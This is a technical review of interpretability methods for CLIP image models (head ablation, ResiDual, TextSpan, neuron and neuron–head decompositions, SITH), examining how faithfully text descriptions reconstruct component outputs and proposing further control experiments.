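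In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues kept far fewer heads. They ranked the heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 by how well each one classified labelled images on its own, kept the best 5% (about 19 heads) and set everything else to zero. They repeated this for ten datasets, of which MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and SUN397 (scenes) appear below.

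| What remains in the sum | MNIST | SVHN | SUN397 | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54% | 41% | 74% | 70% |
| All heads, without MLPs or initial token | 41% | 41% | 59% | 62% |
| Best 5% of heads | 85% | 53% | 71% | 73% |
| Random 5% of heads | 25% | 24% | 27% | 33% |
| All heads, with a learned weight for each | 97% | 70% | 76% | 84% |

The best 5% of heads beat the whole model by three points on average, but this advantage comes entirely from MNIST. On the other nine datasets, the averages are about equal, and these heads did better on two, the same on one and slightly worse on six. The random heads are also a weak comparison, because only about three of the 19 would come from the last four layers.

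In the second row, keeping all the attention heads and nothing else lowered accuracy by eight points on average and by 15 on SUN397, whereas mean-ablating the MLPs on ImageNet lowered it by about one point. Basile and colleagues used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, which may explain part of the gap, but the datasets also differ. Until someone runs mean ablation on these datasets, the claim that the MLPs' direct contributions matter little is well supported only for ImageNet.

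### A higher score is still a departure from CLIP

As with Zhao and colleagues' removal of spurious concepts, a score above the original means the reconstruction no longer reproduces CLIP's mistakes. On MNIST, using the 19 heads that score 85% changes at least 31% of CLIP's predictions, and using the learned weights that reach 97% changes at least 43%.

The experiments that correct for backgrounds also show that removing heads can appear to help or hurt, depending on how often the removed information is misleading in the chosen dataset. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) applied Gandelsman and colleagues' head-removal method to UrbanCars, a dataset in which each type of car usually appears with certain backgrounds and nearby objects. With ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 50.8% on images with an unusual background but fell from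 82.0% to 58.0% on images with the usual combinations, and average accuracy fell by about nine points. The same method had raised this model's average accuracy on Waterbirds from 77.20% to 83.88%.

Selecting heads by accuracy makes the problem worse because it favours any head whose removal fixes an error. To test faithfulness, it is better to choose the group by its agreement with CLIP's predictions or by centred cosine. Basile and colleagues also tried a ranking closer to this, which scores each head by the correlation between its output and the full embedding. The top 5% of heads averaged 71% accuracy, close to the original 70%, though their agreement with CLIP's predictions could be much lower.

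### ResiDual reweights directions within a component

Basile and colleagues also developed a method, ResiDual, that adjusts parts of a head's output instead of keeping or removing the whole head. For each component, they find the principal components of its output on ImageNet, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the output varies along them. Training then sets a weight for every direction. If $x$ is the component's output for one image, $\mu$ its average, and the rows of $\Phi$ the principal directions, ResiDual replaces $x$ with

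$$x'=\Phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\lambda$ holds the learned weights. The new embedding is the sum of all the $x'$. A weight of 0 deletes a direction and a weight above 1 amplifies it. Training uses labelled images from the target dataset and leaves the class texts fixed.

ResiDual used about 43,000 weights and raised the average accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 on the ten datasets from 70% to 92%. A version that left out the MLPs and each head's weakest directions used about 13,000 weights and reached 91%. A trained linear map applied to the finished embedding also reached 91%, but it used 590,000 weights.

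The SVHN results are the clearest sign that the components contain information that is lost when they are summed. The linear map reached 75%, and ResiDual reached 86%. The linear map acts on the final embedding, which is the sum of the components, so it can't recover information that one head adds and another cancels. ResiDual can reduce the weight of the cancelling direction in one head without changing the other head.

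This is evidence about what one could extract from CLIP's components, though CLIP itself doesn't extract it. ResiDual also doesn't start from the original model, because its formula subtracts each component's average without adding it back. Even with every weight at 1, the result is a centred embedding, and its predictions may differ from CLIP's wherever the averages favour some classes. One could turn the method into a reconstruction test by restoring the averages and choosing weights of 0 or 1 to preserve CLIP's own outputs.

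### What the late heads depend on

Because Gandelsman and colleagues edited only the final sum, the late heads of ViT-L/14 still received the full outputs of the MLPs and earlier heads, even in the test that gave 74.12%. They list not measuring indirect effects as a limitation, as do Balasubramanian and colleagues for their own experiments.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues include indirect effects, because they suppress each head while the network is running. Suppressing any one of 11 of the 144 heads lowered mean recall by more than one percentage point. Seven of these heads were in the last layer, as one would expect from the direct contributions, but three were in the first half of the network. Suppressing head 11 of layer 3 (counting from 0) reduced mean recall from 79.9% to 77.2%, a larger drop than for all but two of the 48 heads in the last four layers.

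Early layers contribute little directly in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. If the same is true of this Chinese model, nearly all of that loss must have come through later layers. Repeating the retrieval task with only this head's term in the final sum edited would check that assumption.

The method probably understates the role of some heads. Lin and colleagues do not set a head's output to zero or to its average. They multiply its attention to the image patches by 0.1 and rescale the weights so that they again sum to one. If the head originally gave the class token a share $w$ of its attention, the patches keep a share of

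$$\frac{0.1\,(1-w)}{0.1\,(1-w)+w}.$$

With $w=0.5$, the patches' share of attention falls from 50% to 9%, but with $w=0.02$ it falls only from 98% to 83%, so the head still attends mostly to the image. A head that hardly attends to the class token could therefore be essential but appear unimportant in this experiment. Replacing the head's output with its average at every position during the run would be a more uniform test.

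## Test whether text descriptions can stand in for head outputs

Even if the 64 heads in ViT-L/14's last four layers are enough to classify images, explaining an embedding still means explaining 64 vectors of 768 numbers each. TextSpan is meant to express these vectors using short texts such as "An image with dogs". The test is to replace each head's output with its text version and check whether CLIP still classifies images correctly.

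### How TextSpan picks its texts

The principal components of a head's output have no names, so TextSpan looks for directions that come with a sentence attached. If $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are one head's outputs on $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ is their average, the goal is to find the set $\mathcal T$ of $m$ texts that maximises the explained variance

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\lVert\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k-c_{\text{avg}})\bigr\rVert^2,$$

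where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ projects a vector onto the span of the texts' embeddings. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so Gandelsman and colleagues build the set greedily, one text at a time:

1. Run the model on the images and store the head's direct contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate texts and project each embedding onto the span of the stored outputs. Call the results $r_1,\dots,r_M$.
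3. Take the inner products of each candidate with all the outputs, and choose the candidate $r_*$ whose inner products have the highest variance.
4. Remove the component along $r_*$ from every output, and add it to that image's reconstruction.
5. Remove the component along $r_*$ from every candidate too, then return to step 3 until there are $m$ texts.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same formula. For an output it is

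$$c_k\leftarrow c_k-\frac{\langle c_k,r_*\rangle}{\lVert r_*\rVert^2}\,r_*.$$

Step 5 keeps the algorithm from choosing near-duplicates. Once it has chosen "An image with dogs", a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" adds little.

For example, suppose a head writes into a plane and its outputs on four images are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average is zero and their total variance is 5. The pool has three texts, whose embeddings all have length 1 before step 2.

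| Candidate | Projected embedding | Variance of inner products, round 1 | Share of the head's variance it would keep alone | Projected embedding after round 1 | Variance of inner products, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm colours" | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.92 | 58% | Chosen | – |
| "Night scene" | (0.6, 0) | 1.44 | 80% | (0.216, −0.288) | 0.27 |
| "A letter" | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 20% | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.33 |

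TextSpan chooses "Warm colours" in round 1. For the image with output (2, 1), the reconstruction is then (1.76, 1.32), which leaves an error of (0.24, −0.32). In round 2 it chooses "A letter", and the two descriptions together reconstruct the outputs of all four images exactly.

"Night scene" alone would have kept more of the variance than "Warm colours" did. The rule didn't choose it because a candidate's inner products also depend on its length, and only 0.6 of the length of "Night scene" lies in the head's plane. The rule therefore favours texts whose embeddings lie mostly in the space the head writes to. This is reasonable for choosing labels, since a text that points mostly outside that space describes the head poorly, but it can make the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

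Choosing "night scene" in round 2 would also have given an exact reconstruction, because any two text vectors that are not parallel span the plane. So an exact reconstruction is not evidence that this head has anything to do with letters.

### The test on ViT-L/14

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 late heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 texts per head. They then simultaneously replaced every late head's output with its projection onto that head's texts, and replaced the MLPs and the earlier attention layers with their averages. With 60 texts per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, versus 75.25% for the original model.

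They repeated the test with three other pools of candidates. They give the 72.77% accuracy as a number, but show the other accuracies as curves and describe them in words.

| Pool | Candidates | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General descriptions | 3,498 | ChatGPT, asked for general characteristics of images | 72.77% with 60 texts |
| Common words | 3,498 | The most frequent English words in a Google corpus | Below the general descriptions at every size |
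| Random vectors | 3,498 | A Gaussian distribution | Below the general descriptions at every size |
| Class descriptions | 28,767 | ChatGPT, asked for characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming it | Above the general descriptions with few texts, similar with 60 |

TextSpan selects from the random vectors in the same way as from the texts, with 3,498 candidates in each case. This makes the random vectors a fairer control than 60 directions drawn at random without selection.

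There are about eight times as many class descriptions as general ones, and ChatGPT wrote the class descriptions for the same classes on which the test measures accuracy. Repeating the test with 3,498 randomly chosen class descriptions would show how much of their advantage comes from the size of the pool.

### Why 60 texts keep nearly the whole head

Gandelsman and colleagues describe the result as approximating a 768-dimensional vector in a 60-dimensional subspace. The actual reduction is much smaller, because the outputs of a head in ViT-L/14 span at most 66 of the 768 dimensions. The 16 heads of a layer share a stream of width 1,024, so each works internally with $1{,}024/16=64$ numbers, and its matrix $W_{VO}$ has a rank of at most 64. *From Weights to Concepts* gives a rank of exactly 64 for the late heads of this model. Projecting the output into the shared space cannot raise the rank,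 but splitting the final normalisation's constant equally among the heads can add up to two dimensions, along $P\gamma$ and $P\beta$.

So 60 independent directions inside this space leave out only four to six dimensions, whatever sentences they come with. For comparison, a random $m$-dimensional subspace of an $r$-dimensional space keeps a share $m/r$ of a vector's squared length on average:

| Directions per head | Share kept, random directions within the head's 64 dimensions | Share kept, random directions in all 768 dimensions |
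|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1% |
| 20 | 31% | 3% |
| 30 | 47% | 4% |
| 40 | 63% | 5% |
| 50 | 78% | 7% |
| 60 | 94% | 8% |

TextSpan should do better than these averages because it chooses the directions with high variance.

The difference between the two columns shows how much step 2 affects the result. The formula for explained variance uses the original text embeddings, and most of their length may lie outside the head's space. The algorithm builds its reconstruction from the projected embeddings, so the middle column is the relevant comparison. Skipping step 2 would make the test much harder to pass, though it would still have the same name.

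The text version is also barely shorter than the original. Rebuilding one embedding takes 64 × 60 = 3,840 coefficients, while the full outputs of the same heads take 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. With ten texts per head, it would take 64 × 10 = 640 coefficients.

The rank also explains why the general and class descriptions reach similar accuracy at 60 texts. As $m$ approaches the dimension of the head's space, every pool, including the random vectors, must converge to the same reconstruction.

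### What the smaller sets can show

With only a few directions per head, text directions outperform random vectors, which is the evidence that the texts themselves matter. The head's output must vary more along the text directions than along random ones, or its variation along them must matter more for classification.

However, this advantage could come from using any text embeddings, even if the chosen sentences don't describe the head. CLIP's training aligns images with captions, so directions that distinguish captions probably also distinguish images. The predictions also depend on differences between class texts, and directions built from other texts may preserve those differences well even if those other texts are unrelated to the head's supposed role.

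The common words partly address this, because they are also real inputs to the text encoder and still do worse than the descriptions. But they differ from the descriptions in form as well as content. CLIP learned from captions, and a single frequent word such as "the" is hardly a caption. Three further controls would be more informative:

- **Texts from another head.** Rebuild the location head from the letter head's ten texts and vice versa. If the swap costs little accuracy, the texts are not specific to the heads.
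- **Random mixtures of text embeddings.** These keep the general shape of the text distribution but correspond to no sentence.
- **Principal components.** The first $m$ components keep the most variance that any $m$ directions can, so they show how much room for improvement the texts leave.

Explained variance belongs next to accuracy in all three, because accuracy alone may favour text directions.

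Gandelsman and colleagues also expanded the pool after an initial run by asking ChatGPT for more sentences that fit the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. This is a sensible way to describe a head in detail, but it makes the comparison with common words and random vectors less even, since nobody tuned those pools. It also makes a head that responds to colour more likely to receive a list of only colours. Building the pool from one model or set of images and testing it on another would remove the advantage.

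Small sets make the treatment of the head's average important too. The objective concerns deviations from the average, but the paper's formula for the replacement, $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c)$, projects the whole output. Any part of the average outside the span of the texts then disappears from every image, which shifts the class scores in the same way that zero ablation does. With 60 texts hardly anything lies outside the span, but with ten a good deal may. A version consistent with mean ablation is

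$$\hat c=c_{\text{avg}}+\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c-c_{\text{avg}}).$$

With this formula, a head without any texts contributes its average, and each added text restores some of the variation between images.

### Splitting the 2.48-point loss

Not all of the drop from 75.25% to 72.77% comes from the texts, because the test also averages the MLPs and 20 attention layers. Averaging the MLPs alone costs 1.13 points. The rest depends on a number that Gandelsman and colleagues don't report:

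| MLPs | First 20 attention layers | Last four attention layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 75.25% |
| Averaged | Original | Original | 74.12% |
| Averaged | Averaged | Original | $A$, not reported |
| Averaged | Averaged | 60 texts per head | 72.77% |

The early attention layers account for $74.12-A$ points of the drop in accuracy, and the texts account for $A-72.77$. The total drop is 1.35 points, a net loss of 675 correct predictions on the 50,000 images. If $A$ were 73.90%, for example, the early layers would account for 0.22 points and the texts for 1.13.

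Gandelsman and colleagues report that averaging only the early attention layers barely changed accuracy, which suggests that most of the 1.35-point loss comes from the texts. But they also call the losses of one to three points from averaging the MLPs small, so the early layers could still account for much of the 1.35 points. Averaging the early layers could even raise accuracy once the MLPs are averaged, because the effects of separate changes don't simply sum. The texts would then lower accuracy by more than 1.35 points.

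Finding $A$ requires only one more sum over the stored contributions, and the original code is public. Running TextSpan until each head's directions span its whole space also gives $A$, because this restores the late heads' original outputs. The second method works with random vectors as well as with texts, so it also checks the implementation. If texts and random vectors give different accuracies with 66 independent directions per head, the code has an error.

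The 1.13 points assigned to the MLPs also depend on the order of the rows. The MLPs might account for more or less if we averaged them last. The same stored contributions can be used for all eight combinations of the three replacements. Averaging each replacement's effect over the six possible orders would divide the 2.48 points without favouring one order. The same calculation with agreement instead of accuracy is more useful for measuring faithfulness.

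### How well the lists fit together in different models

A reconstruction test doesn't show whether a head's texts share a theme. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, looked for such themes in six CLIP models. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of each model and had ChatGPT name the property shared by each head's texts, guided by five examples they had labelled themselves. They then checked by hand how many texts fitted the name.

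The association score is the share of heads with at least three fitting texts. The entanglement score measures how often heads in the same model share a label, and is zero if every head has its own label.

| Model | Training data | Association | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.145 | 0.520 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.166 | 0.541 |
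| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.453 | 0.359 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.562 | 0.343 |

Even in the best model, only 36 of the 64 late heads have three or more texts that fit their label. In the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp, an open collection of web data, 7 of 48 do.

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The association scores hardly support this for the OpenAI models, since the small ViT-B/32 scores almost as high as ViT-L/14. The large difference is between the small and large open models, and it could have causes other than size. The DataComp model is much weaker than the rest, with 42% accuracy on a benchmark of food photographs where OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reaches 84%, so its heads may have learned less. Gandelsman and colleagues also developed TextSpan on the model with the highest association score, so their pool of sentences may suit that model better than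 the others.

The published lists for that model show how mixed a head's texts can be. The first five texts for one head in layer 20 include "Image taken from a distance", "A close-up shot", a photo taken in Beijing and an image of a novelist. Opposites can appear together because TextSpan measures only how much the outputs vary along a direction, not which way they point. The two camera distances may well reflect something the head responds to, but the Beijing and novelist texts do not fit that pattern.

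The first description listed for another head in layer 20 is "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled entry in the pool. TextSpan can select it because CLIP's text encoder gives every string an embedding, and TextSpan doesn't check whether the string makes sense.

The lists also contain an apparent numbering error. The paper's main table assigns five texture descriptions, starting with pointillism, to head 12 of layer 23, but an appendix assigns the same five, in the same order, to head 0 of layer 22. Anyone who relies on the main table to switch off the "texture head" may remove the wrong one.

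Image retrieval gives better evidence for individual labels. Gandelsman and colleagues took the top text description for each of several heads, including some chosen at random, and retrieved the images for which the head's output had the largest inner product with that text. In most cases the images matched the text. This links the text to what the head responds to, but the test covers only the strongest responses, and they judged the matches by eye.

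### Whether a head keeps its label

Neither score measures whether a head would get the same label from a different set of images. *From Weights to Concepts* criticises TextSpan because its results depend on the images used to produce the head outputs. The output of a head that responds to handwriting will vary little across landscape photographs, so TextSpan may give that head an unrelated description.

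One could measure this dependence by running TextSpan twice on the same head, with different images or different halves of the text pool. If $U$ and $V$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets of $m$ directions, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and about $m/64$ on average for two random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space. With 60 texts the measure is useless, because two 60-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space must share at least 56 dimensions, which gives an overlap of at least 0.93. With ten texts, chance gives only 0.16.

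Even if the overlap is high, the two runs may have different labels. In the example above, "Warm colours" and "A letter" spanned the same plane as "Warm colours" and "Night scene". The labels from both runs are therefore worth comparing too, preferably with someone naming them without knowing which head they belong to.

### What happens without the consistent heads

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues found that CLIP usually loses more accuracy when consistent heads, whose texts fit together, are switched off than when inconsistent heads are. They called a head consistent if it had five fitting texts and inconsistent if it had at most one. A text counted as fitting only if all three language models judging it agreed. The researchers switched off each group by setting its attention weights to zero while the model ran.

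The effect of removing the consistent heads varies widely between models and datasets. The task in Country-211 is to identify the country where a photograph was taken, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Model | Dataset | Original accuracy | Without consistent heads | Without inconsistent heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | Country-211 | 22.81% | 10.72% | 21.79% |
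| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-A | 49.85% | 25.49% | 47.27% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-A | 70.40% | 68.15% | 69.20% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | Country-211 | 26.41% | 16.38% | 25.66% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | Oxford Pets | 54.10% | 56.12% | 57.16% |

Across six models and seven classification datasets, accuracy was lower after removing the consistent heads than after removing the inconsistent heads in 37 of 42 comparisons. The reverse was true in four comparisons, three of them on CIFAR-10, and the remaining one was a tie.

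The two groups may contain different numbers of heads, so as a control, Madasu and colleagues removed the same number of heads as in the consistent group, chosen at random from the rest, and averaged the results over five draws. Accuracy fell much less than when they removed the consistent heads, though the difference was smaller in the larger models.

As described, this control matches the number of heads but not their layers. In the LAION ViT-L/14, most lists in layer 20 are mixed, while layer 22 has clear lists for textures, shapes, letters and seasons. So coherent heads may matter more partly because they tend to be closer to the output. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would test this.

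Switching off a whole head removes everything it writes, including output unrelated to its label. To test the label itself, one could replace a location head's output with its average and restore only the variation along its location texts. For comparison, one could instead restore the variation along an equal number of the head's other texts, chosen to account for the same amount of variance. If the label is right, restoring variation along the location texts should recover more of CLIP's original predictions on Country-211, and restoring it along the other texts should work at least as well on a task where location is irrelevant.

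## Test smaller pieces: neurons, neuron–head pairs and singular vectors

A late head in ViT-L/14 can write in 64 independent directions, and CLIP's training doesn't force them all to represent one concept. A location head may also carry information about vehicles or weather, and a test that keeps or removes the whole head can't separate them. Intervening on selected directions can also work better than intervening on whole heads. In the Waterbirds experiment of *From Weights to Concepts*, deleting only the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for zeroing whole heads.

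Smaller pieces also show what the MLPs contribute. Their direct contributions barely vary between images, but the late heads read what they write.

Researchers have split CLIP into neurons, neuron–head pairs, and singular vectors of a head's weights. These splits follow from the network's equations once the normalisations are frozen. Researchers then approximate a piece by replacing it with a single direction or a few texts.

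### Neurons and the heads that read them

If a neuron $n$ in the MLP of layer $l$ has activation $p_i$ at position $i$, it adds $p_iw_n$ to the residual stream there, where $w_n$ is a fixed vector of weights. Every later head that attends to position $i$ picks up some of this and passes it on. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call the total that reaches the embedding this way the neuron's second-order effect:

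$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl(\sum_{i=0}^{N}p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\Bigr)\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}w_n.$$

The bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the vector after it is the same for every image.

These effects are parts of the head vectors in the original sum, grouped by the neuron whose output the head received. An experimenter can therefore replace them without rerunning the network. The formula keeps the attention weights from the normal run, although neurons affect those weights. It also requires freezing the normalisation at the input of each later attention block, which the sum over whole heads did not. Gandelsman and colleagues divide the leftover constants equally among the neurons, much as they divided the final normalisation's constant among the heads in 2023.

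They tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Accuracy on the validation set fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. For layer 9, they also replaced the neurons' activations with averages while the network was running:

| What the averages replace in layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy | Variance explained by the first principal component |
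|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects, in the final sum | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Neuron activations, during the run | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The unmodified model scores 60% to 62% in the studies of concept decompositions described earlier, so the edit to the sum lowers the score by about 31 points and the edit to the run by only about nine. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair by later layers. This is evidence that CLIP compensates as language models do, but it doesn't show that CLIP has dedicated backup neurons, because removing a whole layer's variation also changes the scale of the stream, and the later normalisations then amplify what remains.

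The largest drop from a single layer was smaller in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, and the drops were spread over more layers. Testing one layer at a time may therefore understate how much the neurons matter in larger models.

### Few images per neuron, and one direction

To find out how often a neuron matters, Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the length of the neuron's second-order effect. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced the effect with its average on all images except those at the top of the ranking, but it fell considerably when they did this only on the top 100. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

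ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons per layer, so if each keeps its effect on 2% of the images, an average image keeps the effects of about 61 neurons in that layer. Those neurons differ from image to image, so the result does not mean that 2% of the neurons are enough. A simple control would be to keep each neuron's effect on a random 2% of images instead.

The next test replaces each effect with movement along a single direction:

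$$\phi_n(I)\approx b_n+x_n(I)\,r_n.$$

Here $b_n$ is the average effect and $r_n$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects on the training images. The paper defines the coefficient $x_n(I)$ as the length of the projection of the image's own effect $\phi_n(I)$ onto $r_n$, but a faithful implementation should use the signed projection of $\phi_n(I)-b_n$. Without subtracting $b_n$, the part of the average along $r_n$ enters the reconstruction twice.

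Gandelsman and colleagues plot the resulting accuracies and describe the drop as negligible in every layer. The architecture does not guarantee this result. Counting layers from 0, a neuron in layer 9 reaches the embedding through the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11, so its effect can vary in up to 24 directions. If it varied equally in all of them, the first principal component would explain only about 4% of the variance, compared with the 48.2% in the table.

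The single direction drops more than half of the variance in layer 9, yet accuracy holds up, probably because it depends on the sum of 3,072 effects. If the dropped parts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel in that sum. The test therefore supports the reconstruction of the whole layer better than the description of any one neuron. Reporting explained variance for both the summed effect and single neurons would show how much cancels.

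Replacing layer 9 leaves the rest of the embedding intact, so even a useless reconstruction would score 29.6%. Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced only one layer at a time, which doesn't establish that single directions would work in all layers at once.

### What a sparse set of texts proves

Gandelsman and colleagues described a neuron in words by writing its direction $r_n$ as a weighted sum of $m$ text embeddings. They chose the texts by orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the text whose inner product with the unexplained part of $r_n$ is largest in absolute value, then refits all the weights. Their three pools of candidate texts were the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common English words, and about 28,000 descriptions of ImageNet classes. They replaced all the neuron directions in a layer with these sums and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation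 set.

With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy approached its original level. The class descriptions did better than single words in small sets, but the difference disappeared in larger sets.

Random vectors could do the same. Suppose the best candidate in a random pool captures a share $q$ of the squared length still unexplained at each step. After $m$ steps, the reconstruction has a cosine of about

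$$\sqrt{1-(1-q)^m}$$

with its target. For 30,000 random vectors in the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32's embedding, $q$ is about 3.4%. Four of them reach a cosine of 0.36, and 128 reach 0.99. Real text embeddings crowd into part of the space, so they may need more steps, but high accuracy with 128 texts is no evidence that the texts mean anything to the neuron. The advantage of descriptions over words in small sets is better evidence, and a pool of random vectors would show how much of it comes from using text at all.

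The published labels are also much shorter than the word sets that pass the test. For one neuron, the label is "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which are only the top four of 128 words. Judging that label requires the accuracy with those four words alone.

Gandelsman and colleagues found better evidence for the texts by using them to fool CLIP. They looked for words that important neurons associate with a wrong class, had a language model write image descriptions containing those words, and generated pictures from them. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer over three runs. Words taken from random neurons produced 0.3 such errors, and words chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two class texts produced 3.3. For the other four pairs of classes, 5.3 to 8.0 pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, more than with any comparison method. The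 texts therefore predict some of CLIP's mistakes, although most of the pictures did not fool it.

### Neuron–head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

The sum for CLIP-ResNet already splits into pairs of a neuron and a head. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Bigl(\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^h\,z_{i,n}\Bigr)W_{VO}^{n,h},$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's value at position $i$ and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is its row of the head's matrix. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* replaces these contributions with movement along one principal component each, and does the same for whole neurons, whose contributions combine all the heads.

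| Reconstruction | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron–head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | – |

The researchers fitted the directions on 1,000 images from ImageNet's test set, using the 50 largest contributions of each pair or neuron. They measured accuracy on the separate validation set.

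For the pairs, the separation hardly matters. The match with the original accuracy follows from the formula above, although the paper presents it as a finding. The bracket is a single number and the row $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is fixed, so a pair always writes along the same direction, which can be read from the weights without any images. An accuracy below 70.7% would have suggested an error in the code.

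A neuron in RN50x16 can write in up to 48 directions, one for each head. The whole-neuron rows show that four of these directions recover all but 0.7 points of accuracy. The paper contrasts this with the vision transformer, where one direction per neuron was enough. The ResNet test is harder, though, because it replaces everything in the embedding, while the transformer test replaces only the effects of one layer.

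### Keeping a fixed fifth of the pairs

RN50x16 has 3,072 neurons in its last layer and 147,456 neuron–head pairs. The researchers ranked the pairs by the length of their largest contributions over the same 1,000 images, kept the top 20% and replaced the other 80% with their averages. Accuracy fell by about 5%. They kept the same pairs for every image, whereas the 61 neurons in ViT-B/32 were chosen separately for each image, so this result does identify a group of components that is nearly enough to maintain accuracy.

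With only 10% kept, neuron–head pairs did nearly 38 percentage points better than whole neurons. Both tests kept about 14,700 pairs, because the neuron test kept each selected neuron's pairs with all 48 heads. The difference suggests that the important contributions are spread over many neurons, each of which matters through only some of the heads.

The group is still large, with about 29,500 coefficients for an embedding of 768 numbers. Ranking the pairs by how much their contributions vary, instead of by length, would avoid keeping pairs that an average could replace.

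The researchers also described each pair's direction with words from the pool of 30,000. With 64 words per pair, the reconstruction was more accurate than the one from whole neurons. By the estimate above, 64 random vectors from a pool of that size would reach a cosine of about 0.88 in 768 dimensions. One pair responds most strongly to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it, but its leading words are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies". None refers to clothing, and the researchers note that the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

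### SITH splits a head by its weights

SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads) is the method that *From Weights to Concepts* presented at the CVPR 2026 conference. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a head's value-output matrix, which rewrites the head's effect on an input $x$ as

$$W_{VO}\,x=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\,\langle u_j,x\rangle\,v_j.$$

The head takes the component of $x$ along $u_j$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_j$ and writes the result along $v_j$. The 64 terms add up to the head's exact output, apart from the biases. The $v_j$ are perpendicular to each other. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 of these writing directions, including 1,024 in the last layer. A large $\sigma_j$ means that the head can write strongly along $v_j$, but how often it does so depends on the images and the attention weights.

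SITH then describes each $v_j$ as a weighted sum of $K$ concepts from ConceptNet, a collection of 1.35 million words and phrases. Nearest neighbours alone could miss half of a meaning. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool contains only "red" and "apple", a single match would name one and leave out the other. SITH therefore builds the set step by step with its own selection rule, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). If $e$ is the part of the vector still unexplained and $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen, a candidate $t$ gets the score

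$$\langle e,t\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle t,s\rangle.$$

The inner product with $e$ favors concepts that improve the reconstruction, and the average similarity to the chosen concepts favors coherence. After each choice, COMP refits the weights, keeping them nonnegative. Suppose the set already contains "red telephone", and two candidates have inner products of 0.30 and 0.25 with $e$ and average similarities of 0.1 and 0.5 to the set. COMP picks the first candidate if $\lambda=0$, but picks the second, more coherent one if $\lambda=0.3$, because the scores are then 0.33 and 0.40.

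For the leading vector of head 8 in layer 23, the concepts include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Such a list describes only one end of the direction. On images where $\langle u_j,x\rangle$ is negative, the head writes along $-v_j$ and pushes the embedding away from red, towards concepts that the list doesn't identify.

### Coherence costs cosine similarity

The researchers compared COMP with two other ways of choosing 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts. They measured the cosine between the original vector and its reconstruction, and had GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each set from 1 to 5.

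- **The most similar concepts.** These sets were coherent but reconstructed the vector poorly, and adding concepts hardly helped because the new ones repeated the old.
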